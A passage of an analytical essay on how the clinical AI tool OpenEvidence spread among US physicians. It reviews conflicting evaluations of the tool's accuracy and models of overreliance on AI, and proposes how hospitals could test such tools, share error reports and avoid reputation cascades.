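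Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses content to the company. These ties are a reason for caution, but the paper contains no claim that the tool is good, and the study did not measure the accuracy of the tool's answers or their effect on patients.

The *JAMA* study also allows a rough check of the company's claim, cited in the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, that more than 40% of US physicians, or about 400,000, consult the tool daily. If physicians made up the same share of monthly users as of all users in the study (58%), about 411,000 of them used it at least once in June 2026. Nearly all of them would have had to use it every day for the claim to be true even in June, and the claim dates from months earlier, when there were probably fewer users. The company may have used a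 looser measure than daily use.

### Was it word of mouth?

The company and its investors credit word of mouth for this growth. They have an interest in saying so, since a tool that doctors recommend to one another sounds better than one that spread because it was free. Colleagues' recommendations probably helped, but it is hard to prove that people adopt something because their peers did, even with detailed records of who knows whom. OpenEvidence also had several other advantages.

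OpenEvidence may have spread quickly partly because it is free. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* describes a voice feature that is free for all users. Clinicians can also sign up without waiting for their hospital to approve or buy anything. In models of cascades, people copy others because their own evidence is weak. A free tool lets every doctor gather some evidence privately in a few minutes, which should make pure copying less common. But in a few minutes a doctor can only find out whether the tool is convenient, and signing up without the hospital's approval skips a point at which somebody might have tested it.

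The tool's sources include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, and a doctor who trusts those journals may also trust an answer that cites them. Jeannot explains that an editorial published with the *JAMA* study warned against this. A citation doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the article correctly or that the article applies to the patient.

Finally, doctors were adopting AI in general. More than 80% of physicians use AI for work, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospital doctors at one academic hospital and found that they mainly used AI to supplement other sources and preferred a platform made for medicine. A doctor who had decided to try AI would have found OpenEvidence an obvious choice, whatever her colleagues were using.

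When the physicians' network Sermo asked its members about OpenEvidence, 24% of respondents said it saves time and 13% called it too new or untested. One family doctor who uses it often described taking an extra step to verify an answer "if I am suspicious", which is sensible but won't catch an error that looks right.

On 4 December 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the company was offering to build its tool into hospitals' electronic records for free. A hospital that accepts because most of its doctors already use OpenEvidence will be relying on their judgement. New staff may then assume that the hospital tested the tool before installing it.

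### What outsiders knew while it spread

For much of this period, doctors had little independent evidence about OpenEvidence. Veeva's *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a registry entry for a study, says that clinicians were using the tool despite "little to no published data" on whether its answers were accurate. Syfrah (2025) lists a study, first posted in September 2025, that scores the decisions residents make using OpenEvidence's answers. The study was expected to finish in September 2026, three months after OpenEvidence passed 700,000 monthly users.

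The systematic review searched for studies up to January 2026 and still called the evidence "heterogeneous". Larger comparisons followed within months, and two of the most prominent reached opposite conclusions.

### The study that ranked it below general models

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The study used 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. The general models did better on both.

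The study's most useful test used 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its private version of GPT. Three physicians from a panel of twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which AI system had written it. This test also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

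| System | Average score from physicians (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The bottom three systems did not differ significantly from one another. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If the overall score is a simple average of the four qualities, raising OpenEvidence's clarity to 3.5 would have closed more than half of its gap with Claude.

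The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented information. But the test used only 100 questions, so it could have missed an important difference. By the rule of three, a system that gave no harmful answers to 100 questions could still give them up to 3% of the time.

The study changed a lot before publication, according to the published reviewers' reports. The first version involved no physicians. It relied on MedQA and HealthBench, and a single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the HealthBench answers. One reviewer called this circular because OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grading model and one of the top-scoring systems. The reviewer also objected that the models might have been trained on the public questions. Another objection was that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models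 through an API, a direct connection for software.

In response, Vishwanath and colleagues added the 100 private questions and the physicians. They also replaced the single judge with a panel of the same three general models they were testing. The reviewer thought this was better but still partly circular, and wanted the physicians' scores to be the main evidence. As for the websites, the researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API.

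The same reviewer objected that the paper repeated the companies' own adoption figures, including the claim that 40% of US physicians used OpenEvidence, and the researchers removed them. If the figures had stayed in, a marketing claim would have gained the authority of a leading journal, and later writers could have cited the journal instead of the company.

### The study that ranked it first

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence against newer general models. The test set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. An AI model lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. For each question, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the names of the systems, and said which was better in each of five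 respects. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

The main measure was the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, a system with 40 wins, 15 losses and 45 ties in 100 comparisons would have a win difference of 25 points. These are the results when physicians saw the text without citations:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
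|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence also ranked first for completeness and for how easily readers could verify its answers. It won more comparisons than it lost even when its answer was shorter, so length alone can't explain its lead.

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, emailed the invitations, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. The researchers have no affiliation with the company. They fixed their statistical methods in advance, analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions made it hard for the company to influence the analysis, but the physicians who took part may not have been typical.

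OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Those who already liked OpenEvidence may have been more willing to respond. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by inviting both account holders and physicians who had never had an account. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 points among the others.

Jena worked on both this study and the *JAMA* study of adoption, and Samuel Finlayson, one of the company's contacts for the comparison, co-wrote the *JAMA* paper. This overlap is no sign of wrongdoing, but it means that a doctor who hears about both studies isn't hearing from two unconnected groups.

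### Why did the two studies disagree?

The studies differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which one mattered.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked the real questions | Users of a hospital's private GPT | Users of OpenEvidence |
| Who judged the answers | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| How they judged | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
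| How researchers reached OpenEvidence | Website, September 2025 and February 2026 | API, June 2026 |

In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system won. Doctors probably learn what a tool does well and ask it those kinds of questions, so each test may have favoured the system whose users supplied the questions. However, Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence came first on those too, with a smaller win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy, so the source of the questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

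How testers access OpenEvidence may affect its scores. In a third study, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that clinical products scored lower when people tested them by hand than when software tested them through an API, wherever both results were available. The two sets of tests took place at slightly different times, so updates could account for some of the gap. But if the means of access does affect scores, it could help explain why OpenEvidence did worse in the study that used its website. It would also mean that API tests overstate how well the products perform for doctors, who use the website or the app.

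The systems had also changed. Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence four months after the last tests in the other study, and against newer general models. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company released three more models in September 2026 and announced that one, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA. Doctors may now be using a better tool than the one tested in either study, but a perfect score on public exam questions is weak evidence of that, because few of the questions doctors ask come with multiple-choice answers.

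Results from other tests are mixed. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, gave the tool 60 short case descriptions, asked how urgently each patient needed care, and found that it erred on the side of caution. ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies on the same test. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a November comparison of ten models, OpenEvidence scored highest on clinical reasoning, with 0.718 against an average of 0.543. But no model did well at recommending what to do, where the best score was 0.246, from GPT-5.6-sol. This weakness matters more than an exam score because doctors ask OpenEvidence about treatment more than anything else.

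### What an answer leaves out

A system can beat its rivals and still give dangerous advice, so Wu and colleagues measured potential harm directly with a test called NOHARM. They started with 100 cases in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, and made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. Specialists then rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

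This let the researchers count how often a system recommended something harmful and how often it left out something the patient needed. They tested 20 general and medical language models and four widely used clinical tools that look up sources as OpenEvidence does.

Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of these severe errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates and did not differ significantly from one another. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

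At the lowest rate, a doctor who followed the advice exactly would run into a potentially severe error about once in 35 cases. This isn't an estimate of how often patients come to harm, because the cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, the automatic grader was strict about actions that an answer implied but didn't state, and a doctor would normally add some steps of her own.

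Omissions are a particular problem for word of mouth. A user can check a dose or a citation that appears in an answer, but nothing on the screen shows her that the answer should also have mentioned a blood test. She may then honestly tell colleagues that everything in the answer was correct.

Several of the researchers have consulted for Google DeepMind, which makes general models, so any bias from those ties would favor general models. The clinical tools still did better, which makes the comparison more convincing, but it doesn't show how OpenEvidence in particular would do on these cases.

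### Do doctors trust such advice too much?

The same project included a randomized trial that suggests some doctors may trust AI too little. Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including clinical AI tools. The plans were better on average when AI was available, but physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and GPT-5.4's own.

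These physicians volunteered through social media and academic mailing lists and knew that researchers would grade their work, so they may have been more careful than a tired doctor with a full waiting room. The trial also tested GPT-5.4, so it doesn't measure how much doctors rely on OpenEvidence. Still, it is one of the few direct measurements of what physicians do with AI advice, and it doesn't support the idea that they accept all of it.

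When the physicians could use any resource, they chose a range of reference works and AI products. In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in an independent Stanford-Harvard study had chosen it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. It was apparently referring to this part of the trial. In a copy of the announcement, its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, explained the choice by saying that "trust in medicine is earned through evidence".

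Physicians' choice of OpenEvidence in the study is evidence of its popularity. Those who already used it at work would naturally open it there too, whether they had started using it because of its accuracy, its price or a colleague's advice. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the resources physicians chose were associated with better plans, and that comparison was exploratory, since better doctors might prefer certain tools. Someone who reads only the headline could easily mistake a count of users for a test of the tool's answers, particularly with two famous universities' names attached.

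### Is it a cascade of misplaced trust?

For a reputation cascade to have spread misplaced trust in OpenEvidence, doctors would have to be discounting their own evidence, and their shared belief about the tool would have to be wrong. Neither has been shown, and the evidence against each is incomplete.

The high retention rate doesn't prove that doctors have tried the tool and found it reliable, because a much worse tool would also have a high rate. In the imagined department, the assistant that makes a serious error in one of every 200 answers gives each clinician about one noticeable error a year. If everyone who noticed an error stopped using the assistant immediately, and nobody stopped for any other reason, 92% would still return each month. A 90% rate is therefore compatible with doctors being satisfied with the tool themselves, with doctors copying their colleagues, and with errors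 that few users notice.

The comparison by Feng and colleagues is better evidence against pure copying. The physicians who had never had an account preferred OpenEvidence's answers without knowing which ones they were, so its reputation couldn't have swayed them. However, half of the ratings took about two minutes or less, so the physicians probably relied on what they already knew and how convincing the answers looked. If fluent answers mislead doctors in general, users and non-users could make the same mistake without a cascade.

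Whether doctors' shared trust in OpenEvidence is misplaced depends on what they believe about it. Some may think it is better than a general chatbot for clinical questions, which is a reasonable view, though the studies conflict. Others may think its answers are complete enough to follow without further thought, which the NOHARM results suggest would be a mistake with any current system. None of these studies measured how often doctors expected OpenEvidence to be wrong, so their expectations can't be compared with its actual error rate.

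The case is stronger on timing. Many doctors adopted OpenEvidence before they could have known how it compared with the alternatives, and even now the best-known comparisons don't show how often its answers would mislead them. The tool might have grown just as fast over the first two years even if it had been much worse.

### What data would settle it

Independent specialists could test whether trust in OpenEvidence is misplaced by checking a random sample of the answers doctors receive through the app. They would need to record omissions as well as false statements, and the sample would need to include plenty of treatment questions from outside the doctor's specialty. Researchers could show the same doctors a few of the questions and ask how often they expected the answers to contain a serious error. If doctors expected a serious error in one answer in 1,000 and the specialists found one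 in 100, the doctors' trust would be too high, even if OpenEvidence outperformed every rival.

Detecting whether clinicians copy one another requires a different test. Researchers could recruit clinicians who have never used the tool, show them a set of its answers that includes some clear mistakes, and tell a random half how many of their colleagues use it. They could then ask everyone what they concluded from the answers and record who signed up. If clinicians who spotted the mistakes were much more likely to sign up when told that the tool was popular, they would be discounting their own evidence.

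OpenEvidence's records could help explain its growth so far. They presumably include the date each clinician signed up and perhaps whether a colleague invited them. Comparing these records with the dates of advertising campaigns and journal partnerships might show how much of the growth followed colleagues' use and how much followed publicity. But similar colleagues would tend to join at similar times even if they didn't influence each other, so random variation in who received invitations would be more informative than the dates alone.

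The new offer to hospitals creates another opportunity to test OpenEvidence. A hospital group that plans to install it everywhere could randomly choose which hospitals get it first, then compare treatment errors and patients' outcomes before the rest get it. Many doctors at the later hospitals would already be using the free version, which would make any effect harder to detect. Nonalgorithmic suggests also measuring how often clinicians check answers, and whether they keep checking as their trust grows. A study of new users could track this from their first question.

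## What would keep a mistaken reputation from becoming fixed?

To correct a mistaken opinion of an AI system, professionals have to keep gathering evidence about it and share what they find. Two models published in August 2026 describe how using AI could itself hinder this. Experiments with clinicians and the records of expert committees suggest some remedies, although most of that evidence isn't about AI. The remedies also take time, and the delay does harm if it keeps a good system from patients.

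### How checking could die out

In Biswas's simulation, professionals check an AI's answers less often when they see colleagues accepting them unchecked. Each professional judges how attractive it is to accept an answer without checking it:

attraction = expected quality of the answer − cost of using the AI + *s* × share of colleagues seen accepting answers unchecked

A correct answer is worth 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. Social proof, *s*, is how strongly people respond to what they see others do. Suppose *s* is 0.3 and a clinician expects the AI's answers to be worth 0.5 on average. If all her colleagues accept answers unchecked, doing the same is as attractive to her as if she expected an average of 0.8.

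Her opinion of the AI hasn't changed, but she now checks less. Her colleagues see one more person who doesn't check, so they check less too. Everyone also learns less about the AI's mistakes, because in the model only checking reliably reveals them.

As *s* rose from 0 to 0.6, checking nearly disappeared and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The overreliance score is an average over all tasks, in which each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked counts as 1 and each partly correct one counts as 0.5. The change was gradual, with no tipping point, and Biswas thinks this would make it harder to notice in a real workplace.

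Sharing experiences did no such damage, however the network was arranged, because everyone's results came from the same AI. But when people adopted others' opinions instead of learning from their results, well-connected people could shift the group's overreliance. Overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272 when the best-connected people started out as the most sceptical.

Biswas then tried three remedies in a group that used a weak AI for hard tasks, with *s* at 0.3. The last column shows how much worse people did, on average, than if they had always made the best choice.

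| Remedy | Tasks checked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make checking cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |
| Weaken the influence of unchecked use by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Let people see when colleagues check | 100% | 0.07 |

Making answers easier to check did little because people still saw their colleagues accepting them unchecked. When people could see their colleagues checking, each person who checked encouraged others to do the same.

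The size of that success depends on Biswas's assumption that visible checking influences people more than three times as strongly as visible unchecked use. When checking had a weaker influence, the recovery was only partial. Nobody has measured either influence among real professionals.

Checking every answer may also take too much time. If each clinician in the imagined department asks the assistant eight questions a day and spends five minutes checking each answer, that takes 40 minutes, which could be more time than the assistant saves. A department might do better to check a random sample of answers and post the results where everyone can see them. Having clinicians tick a box to confirm they have checked would take even less time, but some would tick it without checking, and colleagues who followed their lead would be relying on checks that never happened.

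### When everyone sees the same AI answer

Colleagues' agreement with an AI system can look like evidence that it is right even when they are only repeating its answer. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* by adding an AI to the original cascade model. In their model, people take turns judging whether a news story is real or fake. Each person has a private impression and can see the earlier judgements, and everyone sees the same AI label.

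Suppose private impressions are right with probability *q* and the label is right with probability *a*, both above one half. The story is equally likely to be real or fake at the outset. If the label reads "real" but the first person's impression is that the story is fake, her odds that it is real are

[*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)].

This is above 1 whenever *a* is greater than *q*, so she follows the label. She would also have followed it if her impression had agreed, so others can't infer her impression from her judgement. The second person is therefore in the same position as the first, and so is everyone after them. Lu and colleagues call this condition the Gateway. They assume that people follow the label if the label and their own impression are equally accurate.

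If the label is right 85% of the time and each person's impression is right 70% of the time, thirty people will all agree with the label. Their agreement adds no evidence, so the chance that they are right is still 85%. An outsider who mistook their judgements for 30 independent impressions would put the odds in their favour at more than 100 billion to one.

If the AI is less accurate than people's own impressions, the first person follows her impression, so some private evidence reaches the group. When impressions are right 70% of the time, the group ends up correcting 62% of the AI's wrong labels but also overturning 11% of its right ones, whereas a group that always follows the AI does neither.

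A group can sometimes do better by giving an AI less weight than it deserves. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a group that always follows it will also be right 80% of the time. If everyone instead treats the AI as slightly less reliable than their own impression, the group will be right about 83% of the time. Following the AI is better only if it is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people judging a news story. The AI was right 75% of the time, while the participants' own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Perfectly rational participants would always have followed the AI, but the average participant gave it about half as much weight as their own impression. About 20% of participants gave it at least as much weight as their own impression,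 46% gave it clearly less, and the rest were hard to classify.

This reluctance kept private impressions in the public record, but here those impressions were almost worthless. Clinicians should have much better impressions of cases in their own field, so more information would be lost if they simply followed an AI.

The AI's prediction also carried more weight when participants saw it before forming an impression. It then counted as much as about six earlier participants' judgements, compared with 3.5 when they saw it afterwards. A clinician who wants to know how good an AI assistant is should therefore write down her own answer before reading the assistant's. Otherwise the assistant may influence her answer, and she may mistake the resulting agreement for evidence that it is accurate.

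### Would it help to use different AIs?

Lu and colleagues also simulated giving each person a separate AI prediction. In a crowd where 60% gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much, this raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99% with a strong AI and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. The separate predictions helped even people who trusted the AI too much, because they were no longer all making the same mistake.

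In the simulation, the AIs' errors were independent. Real products often share an underlying model or were trained on similar data, so the gain would be smaller. Two contracts also cost more than one, and staff would have to learn both systems. A hospital could get some of the benefit by having a second AI, built on a different model, answer a sample of the same questions and having a specialist review the disagreements.

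Another option in the simulations was to call in an expert when a group was slow to agree, since slow agreement suggests that the AI may be wrong. This misses people who trust the AI too much, because they agree at once. With the strong AI and the mixed crowd, the groups that agreed quickly needed the expert most, and slow agreement triggered a review in only 13% of groups.

Trust between colleagues also affects whether they learn what an AI can do. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, simulated classes in which some students used an AI tool and everyone shared their opinions of it. When all the students trusted one another, they all eventually learned how good the tool was. But one person who stubbornly held a wrong opinion kept the others wavering indefinitely between it and the truth.

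When simulated students all distrusted one another, only 1,479 of 9,000 reached the right answer. They moved away from one another's opinions, even when those were right. The simulation suggests that a department shouldn't respond to a bad recommendation by teaching its staff to distrust one another. It would do better to watch for a champion whose opinion of a tool never changes, whatever the results.

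### Recording opinions before a discussion

If clinicians in a department write down what they think of an AI assistant before they discuss it, the first speaker can't influence what they write. The department then has a record of what each person found, including those who would have stayed silent or gone along with the others.

*Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar procedure with 2,941 clinicians. In each of 84 trials, up to 40 clinicians read a description of a patient, estimated the risk of a particular outcome and chose a treatment. They then had two chances to revise their answers. In 56 trials, the researchers linked each clinician to four anonymous others and showed them the average of those four people's risk estimates before each revision. In the other 28, clinicians reconsidered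 their answers alone.

The accuracy of risk estimates, meaning how close they were to the correct figure, rose from 76.3% to 81.3% among clinicians in the networks and from 76.8% to 79.3% among those who worked alone. The share choosing the right treatment rose by 7.3 percentage points in the networks and 4.3 points among those working alone. For treatment choice, the networks had a clear advantage over working alone only among clinicians whose first estimates were least accurate.

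Seeing other people's estimates did not make the most accurate clinicians less accurate. They tended to revise their estimates less than others did, so the group moved towards them. The equal links also mattered, because nobody had the outsized influence that a central person has in averaging models. Centola and colleagues caution that clinicians' real networks often centre on senior people, which can amplify one person's mistake.

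An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of exchange can reduce a bias many people share. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), 840 clinicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. The script was always the same, but the patient was either a white man or a Black woman. At first, 22% of clinicians recommended the guideline treatment for the man and 14% recommended it for the woman.

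After clinicians in the networks had seen their contacts' risk estimates for two rounds, the share who chose the recommended treatment for the woman rose to 27%, and the difference between the two patients was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who reconsidered alone showed no significant change. But even in the networks, nearly three quarters of clinicians still didn't choose that treatment for her. The study also had only seven trials and one video of each patient.

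Neither experiment was about AI. The participants were anonymous, earned money for correct answers and had no senior colleague to please. They also had useful knowledge to exchange, which colleagues judging an AI system may lack. If everyone in a department has seen only the same easy demonstration of an assistant, averaging their opinions will preserve any mistaken impression it gave them.

### What happened when experts stopped voting in turn

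A change in how advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote provides evidence from real decisions. The agency asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs and devices. Until 2007, members voted one after another and explained their votes as they went. The FDA then switched to simultaneous votes, partly because of the economists' work on herding.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the switch to estimate how much the experts had followed one another. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but on average 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. The second figure is lower because an expert who is willing to follow others has no need to when they already agree with her.

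*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from 45% to 26% after the switch in voting procedure. Although the FDA had changed only the voting, the discussions beforehand also covered a wider range of topics. Members shared the speaking time more equally and directed a larger share of their questions to one another. This broader discussion statistically accounted for most of the fall in unanimity. Members could no longer wait to see how others voted, so they had more reason to ask what others thought.

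The committees' advice may also have improved. Under the old system, 6 of the 70 drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. A boxed warning is the FDA's most prominent warning on a drug's label. Among drugs approved without one, 14 of 43 later received one under the old system, compared with 6 of 68 under the new one.

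Newer drugs had spent less time on the market, but the difference in boxed warnings remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes could have contributed. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules, for example.

Secret voting doesn't remove every social influence, and simple herding doesn't explain all the evidence. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at split votes on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If they had simply been copying earlier speakers, they should have been in the minority less often. Some may have felt freer to dissent once the result seemed clear.

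A hospital department could have each clinician record on a form how many of the assistant's answers they checked, how many were wrong and whether they would keep using the assistant. This takes a few minutes per person. The main risk is that people will defend an opinion more firmly once they have written it down. Anonymous forms would reduce that risk and protect junior staff, but the department should still ask which people checked the same cases, so that it doesn't count one test several times.

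### Testing the tool locally first

A hospital that tests an assistant on its own cases doesn't have to infer from another hospital's purchase that the assistant works. Local tests are especially useful when performance varies between sites, as it did with the original Epic sepsis model.

Testing has become more common but is far from universal. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored their models after introducing them.

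Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations. The testing figures are from before most of this growth, so they don't show whether hospitals test these newer tools as often.

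The hospitals that most need independent evidence may be the least able to produce it. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas evaluate their models less often than well-resourced health systems. Large hospitals could help by publishing their test results, including failures and the kinds of patients involved. If they announce only which product they bought, smaller hospitals will be left to copy them.

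Certification by an accreditor doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has checked the AI products a hospital uses. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has launched a voluntary certificate in the responsible use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* explains that the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't validate individual products. Staff who see the certificate could easily think that somebody has approved the AI assistant they use.

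### What if the test is wrong?

A test can give a good tool a bad reputation, or a bad tool a good one. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* describes a test in which GPT-5.1 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, classified 70 invented cases using official definitions of hospital infections. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.7% when its instructions held it more closely to the official rules. A hospital that had tried only the looser instructions might have rejected a model that just needed a better prompt. A hospital that tested the model with the better prompt but then let staff write their own would have trusted it too much.

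A good overall score can also hide a failure on the task that matters. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review from October 2026, mentions a voice-based monitoring system that had a completion rate of 94% for questions about daily activities but less than 10% for questions about treatments. The review also warns that accuracy can fall after a system enters use, so one successful test before launch isn't enough.

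An official test can itself create a cascade. When colleagues disagree about a tool, a published score may seem to settle the matter, and people may stop looking for problems the test didn't cover. The clinical evaluations of OpenEvidence reached conflicting results, which shows why hospitals shouldn't rely on only one evaluation. A second test is most useful if a different team chooses the questions and grades the answers.

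### When is the delay worth it?

Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 84% chance that an assistant is good. A good assistant would prevent two serious errors a month, and a bad one would cause two. The hospital can introduce it now or spend three months on a test that is certain to show whether it is good.

If the assistant is good, waiting means that the hospital fails to prevent six errors. Multiplied by 84%, this gives an expected cost of about five errors. The benefit of waiting depends on how long the hospital would otherwise have kept using a bad assistant:

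- If it would have taken three years to give it up, the test prevents 0.16 × 2 × 36 = 11.5 errors on average, so the delay is worthwhile.
- If it would have taken six months, the test prevents only 0.16 × 2 × 6 = 1.9 errors, so the hospital should start now.

In this example, the test is worthwhile if a bad assistant would stay in use for more than about 16 months. So the case for testing first is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo, for instance because the contract is long or staff would forget how to work without the assistant. A hospital that can't wait for the test can instead make the decision easier to reverse by signing a shorter contract and keeping the old procedure running.

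### Introducing it in stages

A hospital can also test a tool while starting to use it, by introducing it first in a randomly chosen half of its departments. This is much easier to do early, before its staff come to believe in the tool. In the transplant trials and METR's second experiment with software developers, many people refused to go without a treatment or tool they already believed in.

Hospitals often can't train everyone at once, so they could use a lottery to decide which departments get the assistant first. This is arguably fairer than starting with the departments that ask most insistently. It also makes the results far more informative, because enthusiastic departments might have improved without the assistant or might overlook its faults.

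Such comparisons need a lot of data. Suppose 5% of drug orders contain an error and the assistant would reduce this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 6,700 orders in each group, and more if some doctors make many more errors than others. A single department would struggle to collect that many, but a group of hospitals could.

Before the results arrive, the hospital should decide what error rate would make it stop using the assistant. Otherwise, people who have spent a year promoting the assistant will help decide whether a disappointing result counts.

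A staged introduction could also test Biswas's main prediction through the field experiment the paper proposes, which would vary how visible checked and unchecked use are. In some departments, the assistant could display how many of its answers colleagues had checked that week. If those departments then checked more often than others and caught more errors, other hospitals would have good reason to copy the display.

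### Sharing reports of errors

Rare errors are easier to find if hospitals combine their experience. Most clinicians may notice no more than one serious error a year, but a shared register would reveal patterns across their reports, and one hospital could use it to warn all the others.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, gives hospitals guidance on managing AI tools. It encourages them to share reports of AI safety events voluntarily and without revealing who sent them, according to a summary by the law firm Katten, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. That should help clinicians who worry that admitting to a mistake with AI will make them look incompetent.

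However, voluntary reports are poor evidence of how often errors happen. If one hospital reports 12 errors and another reports three, the first may have a worse assistant, more users or staff who check more carefully. Each report should therefore state the system's version and the task, and hospitals should report how many questions their staff asked.

Blinding can also make one incident look like several. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a manager all report the same wrong dose, a reader who can't see where the reports came from may count three failures. Giving each incident a case number would prevent this without revealing anyone's name. Companies may object that a public register will punish the most widely used products, which is another reason to publish the number of questions alongside the number of errors.

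### Saying who paid

If a company pays a specialist to recommend its assistant, her colleagues need to know this to judge how much weight to give her praise. Her recommendation can still be evidence that the assistant is good. If her own trial had a 70% chance of giving the right result, and she would have turned down the fee half the time after a bad result, her recommendation multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 1.3, compared with 2.3 for a recommendation from someone who always reports her result honestly.

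Experts with financial ties to an industry don't always favor it. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that, under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, drug committee members with ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, they were less likely to. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that ties to industry may go along with expertise, since companies have reason to hire people who know the subject. A hospital that ignored everyone who had worked with an AI company might lose its best-informed advisers.

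Disclosures also tend to get lost as a recommendation spreads. The specialist may announce her fee on her first slide, but a doctor who hears about the talk over lunch will probably hear only that she recommends the assistant. A hospital could require anyone who formally proposes a tool to list the people whose advice they relied on, any payments those people received, and the cases they tested it on. This would also reveal when several proposals rest on the same paid talk.
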